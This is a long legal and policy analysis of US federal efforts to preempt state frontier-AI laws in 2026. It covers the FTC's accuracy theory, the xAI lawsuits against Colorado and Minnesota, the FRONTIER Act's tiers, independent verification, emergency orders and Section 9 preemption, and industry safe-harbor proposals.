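Suppose a developer fears liability for discrimination under state law, so it adjusts a hiring tool to keep older applicants from scoring lower on average. If it hides the adjustment from employers, the FTC might call that deception. If it clearly discloses the adjustment, it complies with both the state law and the federal ban on deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception, but wants more than a line buried in the terms of service.

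Disclosure weakens the preemption claim, because a company that can comply with both laws cannot argue that compliance is impossible. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, concludes that the FTC can rely only on the argument that state law obstructs the purposes of Congress. The proposed statement supports this argument with a Supreme Court case on natural gas pipelines, but the Court has since narrowed that approach. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter sketch a better version of the FTC's case, in which state liability pushes developers into changes that would be hard to disclose fully.

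The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) responded on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois. They argued that the FTC cannot declare state law preempted in a policy statement, because Section 5 has no preemption clause and Congress gave the agency no authority to make that decision. The EPA's decision in the Roundup case, by contrast, was backed by an express preemption clause. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) had made the same point about Section 5 in March, before the proposal appeared.

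The attorneys general also disputed that a model has a neutral output for states to distort. Developers choose the training data and stop models from helping to build weapons, and nobody calls those choices deceptive. EPIC added that a company that ignored state consumer protections would be more likely to deceive its customers than one that followed them.

The frontier laws would probably survive even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, because they don't dictate what a model should answer. Arnold & Porter note that states can argue that transparency and risk management duties are compatible with honest disclosure to users. The FTC could still influence companies that fear an investigation, but its statement was only a proposal as of late November 2026.

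### Colorado

Trump cited Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, as an example of a state law that might make models produce false results. The law covered "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended differences in outcomes between groups. The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation.

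Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out its four constitutional claims:

- Free speech: the law would force xAI to change Grok's training and answers to suit the state's views, and to make statements about how it reduces bias.
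- Interstate commerce: the law would regulate work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
- Due process: terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were too vague.
- Equal protection: the law exempted different treatment of groups when its purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The vagueness claim looks weaker than the others because the act defined its main terms, as the passages quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) show. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case with its own complaint, which relied only on equal protection. The department objected to both the exemption for diversity and the duty to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes.

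Neither complaint included a claim that federal law preempted the Colorado act. The equal protection claim would not help a developer challenge SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which don't deal with discrimination. The claims about compelled statements and out-of-state conduct could help, since those laws require companies to publish information and apply to developers based elsewhere.

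No judge decided any of these claims. Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement of the law, and that within hours the court approved the pause and suspended the case's deadlines. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes it as narrower and focused on consequential automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The FTC also objected to the new law, because developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

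Colorado was already revising its AI law when xAI sued. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, had pressed the legislature to delay it in 2025, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). A working group that Polis convened published a draft replacement on March 17, three weeks before the suit. The suit and the federal intervention probably added urgency to the revision.

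### The letter to Utah

The administration opposed a Utah bill before it could become law. House Bill 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, had much the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Unlike SB 53, it also required large developers to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use.

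On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but later died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it.

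The letter did not legally bind Utah's senators. It may have worked because it came from a president of their own party, who had already threatened states' federal grants. Voters seem not to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Illinois passed a stricter frontier AI law the same year, with Republican votes.

### Court rulings so far

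Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling by the end of November 2026. The closest cases are xAI's First Amendment challenges to other state laws.

Minnesota banned AI tools that create nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed a statement in August. The department took no position on whether the court should block the law, but argued that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). However, a state law that goes further than federal law is not preempted for that reason alone unless the federal law sets a ceiling.

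On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban while the case continued. xAI had not sued until nearly three months after the law was signed, and the judge found no irreparable harm, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the case tracker AI Challenge Watch. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and the company appealed the same day.

A California case is closer to the frontier laws. A federal district court refused to block a state law that requires AI companies to disclose what goes into their training data, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defends the law as a way to inform the public. A decision against California would also strengthen developers' First Amendment argument against SB 53.

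## The FRONTIER Act: a federal standard in place of the state laws

Unlike the moratorium and the executive order, the FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties on developers while displacing state laws on the same subjects. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four cosponsors, two from each party, and shows the bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

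Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that she decided to take part because the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with groundbreaking cyber abilities.

### Three tiers of developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but adds help with cyber weapons to that definition. It sorts companies into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

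| Tier | Threshold over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, beyond training a frontier model | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; commission a yearly compliance audit; send a summary of internal-use risks every three months; register every year |
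| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

The spending test partly fixes a weakness in the state laws, which measure developers only by revenue. Under the Act, a start-up that raised $5 billion and spent most of it on training would become a large developer once its three-year revenue passed $50 million. But if it had no product to sell, it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

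Sponsors took much of this from the states. The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois, and the registration duty follows New York's. But the federal version is stricter in several respects:

- A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The state laws list topics and leave the content to the developer.
- A developer that redacted a publication would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.
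- Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Penalties would apply to every frontier developer, not only to large ones.

The bill is weaker on false statements, because it bans only those a developer knowingly makes in a release report. The ban would not cover a false claim in a framework. The bill also lacks a whistleblower section. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That is slightly overstated, since any member of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the bill would not stop a developer from firing an employee for doing so.

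### Assessment by a licensed organization

An auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body, would judge whether the framework and safety measures are good enough.

The standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $50 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would reject a 1% chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, but the standard would not require an IVO to reject the model for that reason.

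The assessment would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, with any corrective actions it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do in response.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

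The bill itself does not require a developer to carry out the recommendations. Pressure to do so would come from publicity, any rules the Under Secretary wrote on corrective action, and the threat of an emergency order. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The developer would still choose its IVO, as it chooses its auditor in Illinois. Licensing offers some protection against a lenient choice, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO whose approved models turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The developer would not get this immunity,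 but neither the IVO nor the Under Secretary would have to check whether the developer could pay a judgment.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws gives an official this power.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, after notifying the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, but no court could block a provisional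 one except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had urged Congress to address the government's use of legally questionable powers that weren't designed for frontier AI against a company without due process.

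### Penalties and the state attorneys general

Breaking the reporting or assessment rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that reported a critical safety incident 40 days late could owe $40 million. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation, but its law has no provision for counting each day separately.

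State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, and IVO reports. It is unclear how much of an IVO report they would see, because one provision lets them receive the reports the IVO sends to the Under Secretary, while another has the developer send them a redacted copy.

An attorney general who opted in could also sue for penalties or an injunction, but would have to give way to the federal government:

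- The state must notify the US attorney general before suing, or at the same time if earlier notice is not feasible. The US attorney general may then intervene.
- If a federal case is already pending against the developer, the state cannot sue over the same violations.
- If the federal case comes second, the court must pause the state's case on those violations. The state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

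Suppose Illinois sued a developer for $30 million over a late report, and the US attorney general then filed a case on the same facts and settled for $500,000. If the settlement were entered as a binding judgment, Illinois probably could not continue its suit. A federal administration friendly to the developer could therefore limit the penalty as well as decline to seek one. The states would also have no part in writing the rules or issuing emergency orders.

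### What Section 9 would displace

Section 9 would bar states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- **Transparency:** disclosure, to the state or anyone else, of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, the results of its tests for them, or facts about a model that bear on them.
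- **Outside auditing:** assessment by anyone other than the developer of its work on catastrophic risks, including any duty to give an assessor access to models, weights or code.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to a government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," or of other events that bear on its potential to cause catastrophic harm.

Four savings clauses preserve some state powers. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers. They could regulate how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI, as long as they imposed no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models. They could protect minors from harms caused by AI, and they could set rules for how their own governments buy and use it.

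The FRONTIER Act would clearly preempt the requirement in California's SB 53 that developers publish frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risk. That requirement concerns transparency, and SB 53 targets AI developers, so the exception for general laws does not apply. California's incident-reporting requirement would also be preempted. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they concern what employees may disclose and how a company must treat them.

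The Illinois audit would also be preempted, since it concerns a developer's management of catastrophic risk. A state could still require employers to audit their hiring software for discrimination. New York's registration duty is harder to classify. Section 9 mentions registration only in its definition of outside auditing, as a requirement an auditor might check compliance with. A developer would argue that Congress meant to displace the registration duty.

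A chatbot rule for minors would usually survive preemption. Pennsylvania's SAFECHAT Act requires companies to include safeguards against chatbot content that encourages self-harm or violence, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). That duty concerns what the product does, so it falls outside all three subject areas, whatever the user's age. The result could change if a state required companies to report each case in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, because such a case could be a "safety incident involving an AI model," which the definition does not clearly limit to catastrophic incidents. The clause on minors would protect the reporting rule as applied to children, but a company could challenge it as applied to adults. The state would answer that the heading refers to "frontier AI" and that the rule concerns the product's use.

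The public safety plan and incident reports in Utah's failed House Bill 286 would conflict with Section 9, but the bill's child protection plan would come under the clause on minors.

A fraud suit should also survive preemption. If a developer promised in its framework to commission two outside evaluations before each release and then skipped them, a state could sue under its general law against deceptive practices. The suit would fill a gap, because the federal ban on false statements does not cover frameworks.

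A failure-to-warn suit is less certain to survive preemption. If a developer knew that its model could help someone make a pathogen and kept quiet, victims might argue that it should have warned the public. The developer would reply that a verdict for the victims amounts to a disclosure requirement, much as the Supreme Court treated Missouri's duty to warn about Roundup as a labeling requirement. The clause for general laws should defeat this argument, since the duty to warn applies to all kinds of products. But H.R. 9925, unlike the preceding draft, does not expressly preserve common-law remedies.

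Section 9's list of preempted requirements also omits whole kinds of regulation. It covers neither a state insurance requirement nor a ban on releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, since a ban would require no disclosure, outside audit or report. A state could also require developers to test their own models, though not to disclose the results. Developers would challenge such laws by arguing that they obstruct the federal scheme, but the Supreme Court has become less receptive to that kind of argument.

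### What "new" means for existing laws

It is unclear from Section 9 alone whether the section would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because the word "new" has at least three plausible meanings.

It could mean new in time, in which case Section 9 would stop only obligations that states adopt after Congress passes the bill. California, New York and Illinois would then keep their laws, but the other 47 states could not copy them. New York's office could enforce the existing act but might be unable to add requirements by rule.

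It could also mean "in addition to the federal duties." A state could then require what federal law requires but nothing more, as under the meat inspection clause. California could punish a developer that published no framework, as long as the state's requirement went no further than the federal one.

Finally, "new" could mean any obligation that did not exist before states began to regulate frontier AI. The sponsors apparently intend this meaning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three laws. The words "adopt or enforce" also support this reading, since a state enforces laws it already has.

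A judge would start with the text and give limited weight to a summary from one sponsor's office. The states could invoke the presumption against preemption, but it is uncertain whether they would succeed. Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new" or by stating that the section applies to laws enacted before, on or after a given date.

### Developers who could escape both sets of duties

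Section 9 separately defines an AI developer as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless it only deploys one. This definition has no computing, revenue or spending threshold. A company that trained a model with half the computing needed to trigger the federal bill's requirements would have no obligations under the bill, yet it could claim protection from state rules.

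A state would have a good argument that the bill does not preempt transparency and auditing rules for smaller models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a smaller model cannot pose one in the legal sense, and a rule about its dangers would fall outside the preempted subject areas. A developer would reply that Congress had no reason to write a wider definition if it meant only frontier developers. The state's argument is weakest on incident reporting, because that definition covers safety incidents involving any "AI model" and does not use the term "catastrophic risk".

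Another gap would remain even without the wide definition. A company might have $2 billion in yearly revenue, train a frontier model, and spend $400 million on AI development over three years. All three states would treat it as a large developer because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would put it in the lowest tier because it spent less than $1 billion. Section 9 would displace the state duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit, and no federal duty would replace them.

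This gap could grow, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set them where they capture the developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances would often be a reason to lower the computing threshold. If better algorithms let a company match today's models with a fifth of the computing, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could be as capable as one that took 1.5 × 10^26, but it would fall outside the bill unless Congress changed the threshold. Raising the thresholds makes sense if ordinary companies eventually train models above 10^26 operations with little risk, but that does not explain why the Under Secretary should be unable to lower them.

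The same problem would arise temporarily because Section 9 has no delayed start and would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and commission their first audits. The duty to hire an IVO would start up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the bill became law in March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework duty that month, and the federal duty might not begin until March 2028.

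### The June draft and its three-year freeze

H.R. 9925 grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, education, cybersecurity and research. It was later split into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

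| | June 2026 draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three subject areas |
| Duration | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No limit |
| Remedies under the common law | Expressly preserved | No separate clause |
| Developers that need an IVO | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
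| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including double back pay | None |
| Emergency orders | None | Secretary of Commerce |

The June preemption clause was broader but temporary. States could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a covered law, which plainly included existing laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could displace all three frontier laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the clause would also apply to a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and to parts of another on marking AI-generated content. H.R. 9925 would probably not preempt the training-data law, because the bill covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk.

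If Congress had passed the June draft in 2026 and then done nothing, its preemption of state laws and its federal duties for frontier developers would both have expired in 2029. Such a deadline gives both sides a reason to negotiate, since industry would lose its uniform rule and safety advocates would lose the federal duties. H.R. 9925 removes the deadline for both the preemption and the duties, so states would have to persuade Congress to change the law if the federal agency proved weak.

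On June 16, 203 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose the freeze. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court," according to Broadband Breakfast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for "productive dialogue," while two software industry groups supported it.

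The narrower clause won over some critics. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June version, backed H.R. 9925 because it left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption.

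### The November rewrite as a floor

Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would convert Section 9 into a federal floor, preempting weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in place. The outline would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for developers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI with few people involved. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text as of November 29. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

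If the federal deadline stayed at 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline for incident reports. The effect on New York's deadline is less clear, because it is also 72 hours and the outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, covers only state laws that are stronger or weaker than the federal standard.

The harder question is who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Judges could decide when a developer sues a state or defends itself against one. That would keep the decision away from an agency with a political interest in it, but rulings could take years and differ between regions, as they did in the truck broker cases before *Montgomery*. Alternatively, the Under Secretary could decide. The statute on electronic fund transfers similarly lets a federal agency determine whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. An agency could answer quickly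 and for the whole country. But the Under Secretary would serve in the Commerce Department, which President Trump ordered to list "onerous" state AI laws, and a hostile official could find that few state laws qualify.

Congress would also have to specify whether courts should compare individual provisions or whole laws. The Illinois audit covers release reports and internal-use assessments as well as the framework, while the audit in H.R. 9925 covers only the framework. If a court compared the two audits, it would find the Illinois audit more protective. If it compared the whole laws, a developer could argue that the IVO assessment and emergency orders make the federal law more protective, so all of SB 315 should be preempted. A provision-by-provision test would be better for states and harder for developers to predict.

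Some comparisons have no obvious answer. If a state made developers publish more about how their safeguards fail, both researchers and attackers could find problems sooner. At a December 1 panel, Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, said Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This could reduce such disputes, since states would have less reason to go further and Congress would not need a clause that ranks their laws.

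The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president must sign them. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

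### The cost of a patchwork

The industry argues for a ceiling because 50 sets of rules cost too much. Its best-known number is a $600 billion estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published it in November 2025 with a count of 1,134 state AI bills that year, 131 of which became law. The estimate assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI and that faster adoption raises productivity, and with it tax revenue.

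Even if those assumptions are right, the figure is weak evidence about the FRONTIER Act. It covers state AI laws in general and depends mostly on the decisions of ordinary businesses that adopt AI. Section 9 would leave state rules for those businesses in place. It would displace rules for the few companies that train frontier models, for whom the cost is small. For a large developer, spending $10 million a year on state compliance would be at most 3% of the $1 billion in three-year spending that puts it in the federal tier.

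Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave more concrete examples at the December panel. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and small firms may leave states where compliance is too hard. These are real burdens, but the frontier laws do not create them, because those laws share most of their definitions and put their heaviest duties on large developers.

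Industry has a stronger argument about future laws, since the next state need not copy California's text as New York and Illinois did. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked for a veto. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who wrote most of the existing frontier laws, won full control of six more state governments in November. A federal floor would not prevent divergence, since each state could go further in its own direction. To avoid that, developers would need either a ceiling or a federal standard strong enough that few states wanted to exceed it.

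The states reply that Congress has been too slow to deserve exclusive control. Tracy Pennycuick, the Republican state senator who sponsored Pennsylvania's chatbot act, told NPR that states see problems first and can respond quickly. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said she would like strong federal legislation but wants states to keep their power until it exists. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling."

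Paxton's condition matters here because H.R. 9925 would create federal rules that are mostly stricter than the state rules it displaces. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, said at the December panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud, which Section 9 largely leaves to them. He objected to the length of the freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." H.R. 9925 has no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

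The Under Secretary would have to review the framework requirements every year and could tighten them as models changed, which partly answers Fiefia's complaint. Whether the Under Secretary tightened them would depend on the administration in office. A state that wanted tougher rules could lobby the Under Secretary or sue to enforce the existing ones, but under H.R. 9925 as introduced it could not write its own.

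## Offers to exempt AI developers that meet a federal or private standard

The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules for every developer, even those that break the federal rules. Several other proposals would give relief only to developers that meet a condition, such as signing an agreement, publishing a safety plan or passing a private assessment. Only one of them, California's SB 813, has become law, and legislators removed most of the relief before passing it.

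| Proposal | What the developer must do | Relief offered | Who checks | How the relief ends | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 | Join a voluntary federal partnership | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security, and other liability protections | Commerce Department, with no set test | Not specified | Congress has not enacted it |
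| OpenAI to Governor Newsom, August 2025 | Sign the EU code of practice or a federal safety agreement | State frontier rules count as met | EU or federal officials | Not specified | California adopted a much narrower clause |
| RISE Act | Publish documents on the model and warn professional users of its limits | Immunity for errors in professional use | Nobody before a lawsuit | Recklessness, or a late update that causes harm | In a Senate committee |
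| SB 813 as introduced | Obtain certification of the model | Defense against injury and property claims | Private body chosen by the attorney general | Decertification or intentional misconduct | Replaced by a weaker version |
| SB 813 as enacted | Commission a voluntary audit | The audit counts as evidence in court | State-approved private body | Nothing to lose | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a plan and follow it until release, or sign the EU code or a federal agreement | Immunity for "critical harms" | Nobody | Intent, recklessness or departure from the plan | Stalled since May 2026 |
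| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing optional: large developers must test, publish and accept review | Some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | No known provision | Private draft |
| Federal testing under the June 2026 order | Give agencies early access to models | None from state law | Federal agencies | Nothing to lose | Voluntary |

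### OpenAI's requests to Washington and Sacramento

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for an AI policy plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that worked on testing advanced models. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security."

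Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional." He did not say what a company would have to do to earn the exemption, and he named no test that a model must pass and no ground for expelling a company. As an example of a state law that companies would be exempt from, he gave California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

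Lehane was more specific that August, when he wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He asked California to consider a developer compliant with state rules once it signed the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they obey the EU's AI Act. A safety agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would also be enough. OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, since it had announced the week before that it would sign the code and had already committed to testing with CAISI.

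Lehane's best argument was that some tests need classified information and national security specialists, which a state doesn't have. But a federal test of a model's hacking ability gives Californians little information about how the company protects its weights or what it will do when a model fails. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objected in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the EU code mostly has developers provide information to regulators and customers on request, while SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans. Lehane also tied the relief to signing the code, and did not say what should happen to a company that signed it and then broke it.

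Newsom signed SB 53 the next month with the much narrower federal-equivalence clause, which covers incident reporting and requires developers to meet the federal standard, not merely agree to it. OpenAI has reduced the duplication without an exemption. In May 2026 it released a single framework that addresses both the California law and the EU code, CIO Dive reported.

### Immunity in return for publication

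Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that differing state liability standards discourage investment in such tools.

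Suppose a radiologist relies on an AI tool that misses a tumor. The patient could still sue the radiologist, but could not sue the developer if it had met the act's conditions. Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the training data, test methods, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's answers, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to human raters. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the tool's known failures.

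These disclosure requirements are extensive. None of the three state frontier laws makes a developer publish its hidden instructions or its guidance to raters. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The standard for the model card is weaker, because the card must be only as rigorous as those of "industry peers." A developer could therefore meet it with a thin card if every other company's card were also thin.

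No agency would review the documents, so a court would examine them only after someone sued. The developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly, or if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault and that failure caused later harm. A developer that discovered on March 1 that its tool misread children's doses would have until March 31 to update its documents. A patient injured on March 20 would have to prove that the developer was reckless in not disclosing the fault. The bill would also preempt state claims that the immunity covers, but not claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee a year after its planned effective date.

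Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have shielded frontier model developers from liability for much larger harms in return for less disclosure. It covered "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

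To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it before release, and publish a short report when it released the model. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar plan could qualify instead by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Lehane had suggested the same two routes to Newsom as a way to satisfy state safety rules, but under SB 3444 they would have led to immunity from damages.

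The conditions were looser than they appear. The plan had to describe how the developer would watch for misuse after release, but the duty to follow the plan ended at release. A developer that neglected its monitoring would have kept its immunity unless the neglect was reckless. A developer could also have skipped the plan and the report if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework also counted, so a company that obeyed SB 53 could have claimed immunity in Illinois without publishing anything more.

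No official would have reviewed the plan. A developer relying on a federal agreement would have had to certify to the attorney general that the agreement existed, but the bill set no penalty for a false certification. The size threshold would also have produced strange results. If a negligent developer's model had helped a terrorist kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, and nobody else had been badly hurt, the victims' families could have sued the developer, but they could not have sued if the weapon had killed 160 people.

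Anthropic opposed the bill, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI testified for it in April, and Cunningham described it as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* In May, however, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped coordinate safety rules, and that the company had been "silent" on the shield.

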